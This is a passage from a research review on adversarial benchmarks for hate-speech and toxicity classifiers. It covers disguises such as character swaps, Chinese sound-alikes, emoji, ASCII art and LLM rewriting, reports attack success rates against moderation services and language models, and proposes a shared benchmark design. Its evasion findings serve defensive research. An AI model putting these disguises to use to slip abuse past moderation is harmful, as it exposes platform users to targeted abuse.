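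ContiGuard, the method Kang and colleagues propose, reduces forgetting by keeping a few examples of each earlier disguise and mixing them into later training. It also uses GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to explain what each disguised text might mean, and gives the explanation to the classifier along with the text. Without those explanations, ContiGuard does worse than ordinary training on all nine types together. For a team that still has its old examples, the simplest remedy is therefore to retrain on everything, which takes little compute for a model as small as BERT.

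The experiment measures forgetting well, but it doesn't record how users' tactics change. Programs generated all nine disguises from the same comments, and the researchers chose their order. Tracking real disguises over time would require dated posts from several years, including posts that platforms had removed.

### Chinese disguises

How users disguise words also depends on the writing system. Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation, so a user can replace one character with another that sounds the same. A spelling corrector may miss the change because the replacement is also a real character. Users also replace words with emoji, sometimes picturing something whose name sounds like the intended word.

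In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied both disguises to 4,582 Chinese sentences, half of them offensive. Where possible, they chose harmless sentences that also contained swearwords. They replaced about 30% of the characters in the sound-alike version, because higher rates made the sentences hard to understand. The table gives the macro F1 of GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, with instructions in each language.

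| Instructions | Original sentences | Sound-alike characters | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| English | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The language of the instructions can affect the score more than the emoji disguise does. With Chinese instructions, the emoji lowered GPT-4o's score by four points. Switching the instructions to English lowered the score on the same emoji sentences by another 13 points.

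Xiao and colleagues expected adding pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, to help with the sound-alikes, since the original and its replacement should have the same pinyin. They report that it lowered every model's performance on sentences with sound-alikes, but their results for GPT-4o show a small improvement, from 0.73 to 0.74 with Chinese instructions and from 0.71 to 0.72 with English ones. Pinyin did lower GPT-4o's scores on the original sentences.

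A model can also label a text correctly while misreading it. GPT-4o correctly labelled one disguised insult as offensive, but its explanation was partly about domestic violence, which the sentence didn't mention. Xiao and colleagues found such errors by comparing the model's explanations with a human annotator's. F1 alone would not have revealed them, because it is calculated only from the labels.

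### Language models and misspellings

Language models seem to cope fairly well with the simplest misspellings. In tests by Kang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini got 80% of NoisyHate right, compared with Perspective's earlier 67%. It did much worse on DynEscape, probably because NoisyHate changes only one word per sentence, while DynEscape's disguises are more extreme. Its accuracy on DynEscape was 69.5%, down from 85.8% on the same comments without disguises. Kang and colleagues don't give its score on NoisyHate's unaltered sentences, so we can't tell how much the misspellings lowered its accuracy there.

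Becker and colleagues got a far worse result for omni-Moderation, the OpenAI service they attacked when they repeated HateBench. DeepWordBug got 71% of the original hateful seeds past it, and 67% of a newly drawn set. In a check of only ten altered texts, about 80% were still as hateful as the originals, which would put the valid success rate at roughly 57%.

The two results are compatible because NoisyHate gives a model one fixed version of each sentence, while an attack program can keep trying. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the altered versions of a post, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 12 attempts gets through is

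1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%.

An attacker's attempts aren't independent, since they all start from the same post, but a model can handle most single misspellings correctly and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. A benchmark of fixed texts measures only how well the model handles single misspellings.

### Posts that language models rewrite

Language models can also disguise a post by rewriting all of it. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which models kept the meaning of a false claim but changed its style, sentiment or signs of credibility. A classifier that associates misinformation with a certain way of writing may miss the rewritten claim. In Przybyła and colleagues' tests with limited queries, rewriting had its clearest advantage on news articles, which are too long for an attacker to try every possible change.

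*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2023) reports how well GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, detected disinformation in posts written by people and in posts that a language model had rewritten to different degrees. Its average score across seven wordings of the instructions was 0.71 on the human posts and 0.61 on posts with minor rewriting, where it scored lowest with every wording. On longer articles, minor rewriting made almost no difference (0.72 and 0.71).

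Rewriting often changes the meaning of the message as well. Becker and colleagues read ten paraphrases that had got past Perspective and found that five no longer targeted the same group and four were no longer hateful. They suspect that the paraphrasing model's safety training was partly responsible.

Safety training also affects which models researchers can use to build new collections. Becker and colleagues sent the same 1,836 requests to each of nine language models. GPT-4 and two newer OpenAI models wrote no hateful texts, while the openly available Mistral 7B wrote 1,253. Researchers can learn little about how the strongest models would write hate speech from a collection built with models that comply, although people who want to produce hate speech would probably choose such models too.

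Shen and colleagues concluded that classifiers do worse on text from newer language models. In Becker and colleagues' rerun, omni-Moderation's F1 was 0.94 on texts by GPT-3.5 and 0.66 on texts by GPT-4. Part of this gap arises because 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts were hateful, compared with only 30% of the GPT-4 texts. If omni-Moderation's precision and recall were both 0.94 on the GPT-3.5 texts, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 0.82 on the GPT-4 texts. The rest of the gap suggests that GPT-4's texts were harder to classify.

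A different kind of collection is used to detect whether a person or a machine wrote a post. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) pair posts by real users with machine-written imitations, in several languages and from several platforms. These pairs are useful for finding bots, but they can't replace a test of whether a classifier recognises abuse, because plenty of machine-written posts are harmless.

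### When the test is in the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, where most of these test sets are freely available, often with the labels next to the texts. A model may therefore have seen the answers. If it has memorised the labels for a share m of the test and gets a share a of the remaining texts right, its measured accuracy is

m + (1 − m) × a.

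With 40% of the test memorised and a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy would be 82%.

The most direct way to check whether a model was trained on the test texts is to search its training data for them, as Shubeli and colleagues did with OLMo. This is possible only if the developer publishes the training data. Disguised texts make the search harder. A search for a comment containing "id1ot" won't find the original with "idiot", so researchers have to search for the originals too.

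If a model was trained on the seeds but not on their disguised versions, a disguise can appear more damaging than it is. Memorizing the seeds inflates the model's score on the ordinary texts, so the score falls further when the texts are disguised. This may have happened with Detoxify in the DynEscape tests. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's comments, the source of DynEscape's seeds, and the accuracy of its original version fell by 30% relative to ordinary text.

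Researchers can also test a model on texts written after its training data ends, as *Fighting Fire with Fire* did with GPT-3.5. The model may score lower on the new texts because it had memorised the old ones, or because the new posts discuss new events and are harder. To help tell which, researchers can run an older model that can't have seen either set. If its score falls just as much, memorisation is probably not the reason.

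A third check is to build a new set by the same method as the old one. Becker and colleagues did this for HateBench and tried transfer attacks, in which the altered texts are developed using a copy of each classifier. The attacks worked better against omni-Moderation on the new set than they had against OpenAI's older model on the original set. Becker and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have improved its service mainly on texts like HateBench's. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because both the model and the texts changed. The version of omni-Moderation they tested also dates from September 2024, before the HateBench paper came out in 2025, so OpenAI can't have trained it on texts released with the paper.

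### Which collections are still hard?

The table compares language models' results on disguised texts with their results on the originals, where both are available.

| Collection | Model | Measure | Original texts | Disguised texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyHate | GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy | – | 80% |
| DynEscape | GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy | 86% | 70% |
| ToxiCloakCN, sound-alikes | GPT-4o | Macro F1 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
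| ToxiCloakCN, emoji | GPT-4o | Macro F1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| SoftHateBench, vaguest version | GPT-5 mini | Share flagged | 92% | 50% |

HateCheck as a whole is no longer difficult, since Vidgen and colleagues' final classifier passed nearly all of it. Language models still struggle with some of its tests in other languages. In TaeBench's published results, Llama Guard missed most toxic texts and NeMo Guardrails flagged many harmless ones, but these systems are too old to show whether the benchmark is still hard.

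DynEscape was hard for GPT-4o-mini, but a BERT classifier trained on all nine disguises got 86% right. Most DynEscape texts therefore still contain enough information to classify them, and a stronger model might do so without special training. SoftHateBench leaves less room for improvement, because people also missed the hostility in many of its vaguest texts. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) report in *Evading Toxicity Detection with ASCII-art* that attacks using pictures made of text characters succeeded every time against the language models and moderation tools they tested.

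The newest model in the table, GPT-5 mini, came out in August 2025, and the two GPT-4o models are from 2024. The scores show which disguises were difficult for those models. Much stronger models were available by late 2026, and some of these collections may already be too easy for them.

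## What would a shared adversarial benchmark need?

No collection described so far combines disguised texts checked by people, altered harmless texts, a hidden test set and reference classifiers that will stay available. Each of these exists somewhere, so building a shared benchmark mostly means combining them. A first version should cover one language and one written rule, because every further language or rule needs its own texts and annotators.

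### What to record about each text

The table shows a possible record for the invented comment used earlier.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | "You are an idiot" | Checking whether a classifier catches the comment before anyone alters it |
| Altered text | "You are an id1ot" | Testing the classifier on the disguise |
| Type of change | Digit in place of a letter | Scoring each disguise separately |
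| Origin | A program, with its version, settings and attacked classifier | Telling users' own disguises from artificial ones |
| Dates | Seed from March 2026, altered in May 2026 | Working out which models may have trained on the text |
| Language | British English | Finding dialects that a classifier handles badly |
| Platform | Comments on a news site | Comparing short posts with long ones, or one community with another |
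| Rule | "No personal insults", version 2 | Saying what the label means |
| Labels before | Abusive: 5 of 5 annotators | Confirming that the seed is abusive |
| Labels after | Abusive: 4 of 5 annotators | Confirming that the altered text still is |

With the origin field, researchers who compare several classifiers can leave out texts that a program developed to fool one of them.

Annotators should label the altered text without seeing the original. Someone who has just read "idiot" can recognize the word even when it is heavily disguised, but readers on a platform see only the disguised version. The benchmark should record every annotator's vote under a code number, so that researchers can see who changed their mind and who disagreed from the start.

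Two documentation standards cover the collection as a whole. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists questions for a dataset's creators about its purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. One question is whether the dataset relies on outside material, such as tweets, and whether anyone guarantees that the material will stay available. Creators who shared only tweet IDs would have had to say that there was no such guarantee.

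Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, focus on who wrote a dataset's texts, who labelled them, and who selected them and why. As an example, they documented Waseem and Hovy's dataset of hate speech tweets after talking to its creators. They note that the creators picked some prolific users of the search terms and collected those users' timelines. This helps explain why two people wrote most of the hateful tweets, a problem that Arango and colleagues measured only in 2019.

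Neither standard replaces the individual records. Gebru and colleagues say that datasheets are not meant for tracking where data came from or how versions differ. Many creators also leave out the information that matters most for a benchmark. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that public datasets' documentation is most complete on uses and least complete on collection and processing. A shared benchmark could avoid these gaps by having its software reject any contribution with empty fields.

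### Which texts to keep apart

The organisers should divide the seeds, not the altered texts, between a public set and a hidden test set, so that all versions of a seed are in the same set. Otherwise a classifier could be trained on "You are an id1ot" and then tested on "You are an idi0t".

Such leaks are easy to overlook. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used school maths questions that exist at several difficulty levels, and at first split them separately within each level. As a result, nearly all the original questions in one part also appeared in the other at a different level. Correcting the split hardly changed the main result, but Qiu had to redo the analysis to find that out. For social media posts, the organisers should also keep each author's posts in the same part, and take hidden seeds from new material, since many classifiers have been trained on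 the well-known datasets.

Some types of disguise should appear only in the hidden part. In Kang and colleagues' tests, classifiers trained on one type often did no better than guessing on others, so a test with only familiar types would make a classifier look more robust than it is. For example, the public part might contain lookalike characters and synonyms, while the hidden part adds phonetic spellings. The organisers would then publish separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar types.

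The public files also need to be kept out of training data. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) recommend in *BetterBench* that test texts be encrypted or carry a unique string of characters that lets developers find and remove the files. They acknowledge that benchmark organisers cannot force developers to do this.

### How many seeds?

Suppose the organisers want to measure an attack success rate of about 80% to within 2.5 percentage points. If p is the rate and d the margin of error, the number of independent seeds they need is

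n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² = 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.000625 ≈ 980.

The 980 seeds must be ones that the classifier catches before the attack. If it catches 80% of harmful seeds, the benchmark needs 980 / 0.8 = 1,225 harmful seeds.

Making several altered versions of each seed is cheaper than finding new seeds, but it adds less information. If a classifier misses one misspelling of an insult, it will probably miss others. Let m be the number of versions of each seed and ρ the correlation between the results for two versions of the same seed. The variance of the measured rate is then larger than for the same number of independent texts by a factor called the design effect:

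design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for versions of the same maths question. The table shows what that value would mean for an 80% success rate.

| Seeds | Versions of each | Altered texts | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 1 | 980 | ±2.5 points |
| 98 | 10 | 980 | ±6.9 points |
| 980 | 5 | 4,900 | ±2.2 points |
| 4,900 | 1 | 4,900 | ±1.1 points |

Producing five versions of each seed instead of one barely improves precision, but using five times as many seeds cuts the margin of error by more than half.

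The value of ρ for disguised posts is unknown. Qiu's 0.74 comes from a small language model answering maths questions, but ρ was only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. For ten misspellings of one word, ρ is probably closer to 0.74, while a misspelling, a synonym and a complete rewrite of the same post have less in common. The organisers could estimate ρ from existing results before they collect anything. TaeBench is suitable for this pilot because Zhu and colleagues released it with the seed and attack settings for each altered text.

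Making several versions of each seed is still useful for comparing disguises, because it applies each disguise to the same easy and difficult seeds. A reasonable compromise would be three versions per seed: one with changed characters, one with changed words and one rewritten.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the difference between two systems on each text instead of comparing their averages. If two classifiers each miss 80% of 980 altered texts, the difference between their miss rates has a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points when each classifier is tested on a separate sample. If both are tested on the same texts and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to 2.5 points. This method works best with the share of all altered texts missed, because two classifiers' attack success rates usually cover different seeds.

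Miller also recommends reporting the number of groups of related questions along with the total number of questions. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, ignoring the groups made the standard error (the usual measure of a score's uncertainty) a third of the correct size.

The number of harmless posts needs a separate calculation. If a classifier flags none of 980 harmless posts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (3/980), because a classifier with that rate has a 5% chance of flagging none of them. In the earlier example, where 1% of posts were hateful, 95% precision required a false positive rate of 0.04%. To show that its rate is that low, a classifier would have to flag none of about 7,500 harmless posts.

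A shared benchmark needs ordinary posts, which can come from a random sample, and people would need to read only the few that a classifier flags. It also needs about as many altered harmless texts as altered harmful ones, because ordinary posts can't show whether a classifier treats odd spelling as abuse.

Scores for a single language or disguise may rest on far fewer texts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formulas for margins of error are unreliable below a few hundred items. It found that they also fail for groups of related questions, where only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave accurate intervals at every sample size tested. A benchmark with 60 texts in a language should use such a method or leave that language out of the ranking.

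### How to score a classifier

For each classifier, the organisers should publish:

- the false negative rate on harmful seeds and on their altered versions;
- the false positive rate on ordinary harmless posts and on altered harmless texts;
- the attack success rate and robust accuracy, with the counts behind them;
- the share of successful attacks that people judge to have kept their label, and the success rate after this correction;
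- the number of queries the attacker made.

Publishing the counts lets readers recalculate a rate with another denominator. Robust accuracy also depends on the mix of texts, so the share of harmless texts has to stay fixed from year to year.

The organisers should set every classifier's threshold by the same rule, using posts that are not in the test set. For example, they could run each classifier on 5,000 ordinary harmless posts and set its threshold so that it flags 50 of them, or 1%. This would prevent a classifier from appearing robust merely because it gives every post a high score. The organisers can't set thresholds for services that return only a yes or no, so they should report those results in a separate table.

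Measuring how well a classifier resists repeated attempts requires a second test. In this test, attack programs work on the seeds directly, and the organisers report the attacks' success rate after, say, 10, 50 and 250 queries. Each attack produces new texts, so people have to check a sample of them.

That check need not take long. For the InCrediblAE contest, Przybyła and colleagues asked each team to spend about an hour judging 100 pairs of texts, and the organisers judged the same pairs. At that pace, judging all 600 pairs twice took about 12 hours. The check reversed the automatic ranking. If a benchmark counts the human judgements, teams should not judge their own texts.

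Every round should include the same few open classifiers, with the model files, instructions and settings saved. The test also needs version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues list ten requirements for a measuring tool, including a citable version of each release. They cite the lm-evaluation-harness, a free program for testing language models, as a working example. When its contributors change a test in a way that affects comparisons, they raise the test's version number and record the date and reason.

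Few benchmarks meet even basic standards of this kind. Of the 24 AI benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues examined, 14 had neither repeated runs of the same model nor any measure of uncertainty. Only three had an easy-to-run script that reproduced all the results in the original paper.

### Shared task, leaderboard or yearly rounds?

A shared task is a contest with a deadline, in which teams work on the same data and organisers score the results. The InCrediblAE shared task produced new attacks, comparable scores and human judgements with only six teams. The organisers kept one classifier secret until the last week, which left teams little time to tailor their attacks to it. But anyone who invents an attack or a classifier after the deadline has to organise their own comparison.

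On a hosted leaderboard, developers can submit classifiers at any time. The host runs each one on hidden texts and returns only the score. But each score reveals a little about the hidden texts, and a developer who submits many versions can keep the one that happens to fit them best.

The size of this effect depends on the number of texts. With 980 independent texts and a true rate of 80%, chance moves a score by about 1.3 points in a typical test. The best of 100 equally good classifiers would look about three points better than it is, or about ten points better with 100 texts. In practice the overestimate would be smaller, because versions of one classifier make similar mistakes. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks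 by 2024.

Selective publication can inflate benchmark scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points on the site's scale.

One remedy is to divide the hidden texts again. *The Ladder* (2015) explains that the contest site Kaggle calculates its public ranking on one part of the test set and the final ranking on another. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows contests in which the two scores diverged, a sign that teams had tuned their models to the public part.

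The private test set has to be large. *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a search engine leaderboard, found that the top system on 5,793 public queries ranked third or fourth on average on the 45 private ones. Forty-five queries are too few for a stable ranking, so the drop may not be due to tuning on the public queries. A moderation leaderboard should also limit submissions and publish every score.

Hosts also close down, but a benchmark can outlast its host. CodaLab, a free site for scientific contests, ran for 13 years before its organisers moved to a successor, Codabench. According to Letournel (2026), in *Migration from Codalab to Codabench production server*, CodaLab stopped processing submissions on 20 January 2026. Codabench accepts the old contest files, so organisers who moved them could continue their contests. A benchmark should keep its texts, code and classifiers in a package that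 another host can run.

The third option is to collect new texts every year. This deals with outdated disguises and leaked answers, but yearly scores are comparable only if something stays the same, and the saved open classifiers can serve as that fixed reference. If one of these unchanged classifiers catches 70% of the altered texts one year and 60% the next, the new texts are harder for it. A competitor whose score fell from 75% to 70% over the same period would have fallen by less than the unchanged classifier.

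Adding rounds can also stop reducing error when people collect only texts that fool the latest model. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analysed a process in which each new model trains on the original data plus the mistakes of all earlier models. If each model misclassifies a share ε of the texts it trains on, a majority vote of the first three can bring the error down to the order of ε², or around 0.25% when ε is 5%. But they prove that the error may fall no further, however many rounds follow, because later models may misclassify texts that earlier ones got right.

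Wrong labels are a more practical concern. Suppose annotators mislabel 2% of 10,000 texts. A model that is wrong about 10% of the texts will disagree with about 1,160 labels, of which 180 (16%) are wrong. If the model is wrong about only 1%, it will disagree with about 296 labels, of which 198 (67%) are wrong. As models improve, more of their apparent mistakes are really the annotators' mistakes, as a proportion of the total. Shirali and colleagues prove a similar result for their process.

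The organisers can avoid most of this by choosing many of each year's texts without reference to any model and keeping those that fool none. The most practical arrangement is probably a hosted test with hidden texts, which the organisers renew each year through a small shared task. Dynabench already offers much of the software. *Dynatask* (2022) describes features that let outside groups set up their own tests on Dynabench with a short configuration file, including tests in which people try to fool a model.

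The organisers should also plan how to retire the benchmark. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes criteria for retiring benchmarks and notes that a dataset is easier to withdraw when each version has a permanent identifier. If several classifiers handle a disguise as well as people do, the organisers should archive it and stop counting it in the ranking.

### Who gets the texts?

The documentation, the scoring code and a few hundred mild examples can be open to everyone. Researchers who want the full public part would apply for it and agree not to share the texts, identify who wrote them or train a model to produce abuse. Only the organisers would hold the hidden part.

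Controlled access discourages casual misuse, but one careless recipient can leak the whole dataset. Controlled access can also exclude people without a university position, so the rules should state who qualifies and how quickly the organisers must reply to applications.

Commercial classifiers are also hard to test securely, because a platform is unlikely to hand over its model, and sending the hidden texts to its servers reveals them to the company. The organisers could set aside some texts for a single use with each company, which is expensive, or rely on a contract. Neither is as secure as running a downloaded model offline.

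Licensing is simple when the organisers pay people to write the seeds, but difficult when the seeds are real posts. For the Perspective scores, Hartmann and colleagues avoided this difficulty by releasing IDs without texts. That doesn't work as well for adversarial examples, because an altered post usually contains nearly all of the original. The organisers could instead publish the post's ID and an edit instruction, such as "replace the 14th character with 1". Researchers could rebuild the text only while the post is online, which respects deletions but brings back the problem of disappearing data.

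Removing usernames does little to hide who wrote a post, since anyone can search for its exact words. Gebru and colleagues ask dataset creators whether the people in a dataset consented to its use and can withdraw that consent. A benchmark that uses real posts needs a contact for withdrawal requests and a deadline for acting on them.

If the organisers of a benchmark store each classifier's decision on each text, they can delete texts later and still compare old results with new ones. Deletions can change a score. For example, if an attack succeeds on 784 of 980 texts, or 80%, and the organisers delete 20 texts, the rate will end up between 79.6% and 81.7%, depending on which texts they remove. With the stored decisions, they can recalculate all the old scores without the deleted texts and publish them under a new version number.

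Annotators also have a claim to privacy. Their age, ethnicity and native language can help explain how they vote, but in a small team those details may identify them. Bender and Friedman suggest asking permission and giving ranges instead of exact values.

### The people who read the abuse

A hidden test set with 1,225 harmful and 1,225 harmless seeds, each with three altered versions, would contain 9,800 texts. If five people label each text and each label takes 45 seconds, the labelling will take about 610 hours, roughly half of it spent reading abuse. At the £16 an hour that earlier projects paid, the labels would cost about £9,800, not counting training, breaks or the writing of the texts.

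In *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022) warn that repeated exposure to harmful text can traumatise the people who work with it. They recommend explaining the risks before work starts, talking to annotators regularly, letting them give feedback anonymously and providing psychological support. They also advise programmers to build their software with dummy text and use the real data only when necessary.

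One of their suggestions, masking harmful words, fits this work badly because annotators have to judge the spelling. The organisers can instead reduce exposure by using mild insults wherever the test concerns the disguise and not the severity of the abuse. "Idiot" is enough to test whether a classifier recognises a word when a digit replaces a letter. The organisers would still need some severe texts, because a classifier may respond differently to them.

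Anyone who invites the public to write or rate harmful material has the same duties. *DataPerf* (2022) describes a contest on harmful images in which participants received guidance on preparing for the work, a way to contact the organisers and links to psychological support.

### Objections to a shared standard

A shared benchmark could impose one definition of harm on everyone, much as Perspective did. The best way to avoid this is to store the written rule and each annotator's vote, and to label the same seeds under several rules. A platform could then select the seeds that break its own rule and measure how many its classifier misses once they are disguised.

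Even if a benchmark labels texts under several rules, someone must still decide who writes the rules and who chooses the annotators. Kirk and colleagues cite research in which annotators with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black language as less toxic, so different annotators could produce different majority labels for the same texts. They argue that people who are often targets of abuse should shape its definition. The organisers can involve these people and publish the disagreements, but a popular benchmark will still influence which kinds of harm developers work on.

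Another worry is that publishing attacks teaches people to evade moderation. This worry is weak for familiar disguises, because users invented many of them and the attack toolkits are already public. Publishing the texts also helps developers. Zhu and colleagues' small classifier missed far fewer disguises after training on TaeBench.

The objection is much stronger for a new way of disguising text that still works against a named service. In that case, the organisers should tell the company first and publish only the success rate until the company has fixed the problem. This procedure doesn't protect small sites that run an old open classifier and have nobody to update it. They would be exposed whenever the attack was published, and keeping it secret would still leave them exposed to anyone who discovers it independently.

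Developers will also tune their systems to the benchmark. The same training on TaeBench made the classifier flag more altered harmless texts, and a benchmark that counted only missed harmful texts would not have penalised this. Scoring both kinds of error, keeping some types of disguise secret and replacing the texts each year make tuning harder, and tuning that succeeds under all these conditions is close to real improvement. But no scoring rule can stop developers from neglecting what the benchmark leaves out, such as images or long conversations.

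The objection without a good answer concerns maintenance. Every year, somebody has to collect new texts, respond to deletion requests, look after annotators and repair software, and universities reward new papers far more than this work. Hartmann and colleagues argue that earlier attempts at shared moderation tools stalled for this reason rather than technical ones. They want funders, conference committees and academic promotion committees to give such work more credit.

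That would help, but none of those bodies has to act. A non-profit host is a more concrete solution. Dynabench's move from Meta to MLCommons shows that a benchmark can continue after its first sponsor's involvement ends. However, Dynabench is general software, and a moderation benchmark also needs people who know the current slang in each language. Labelling a new test set costs about as much as a few months of one researcher's salary, so a single grant could pay for the first edition, but it is much harder to keep paying someone to run later editions.
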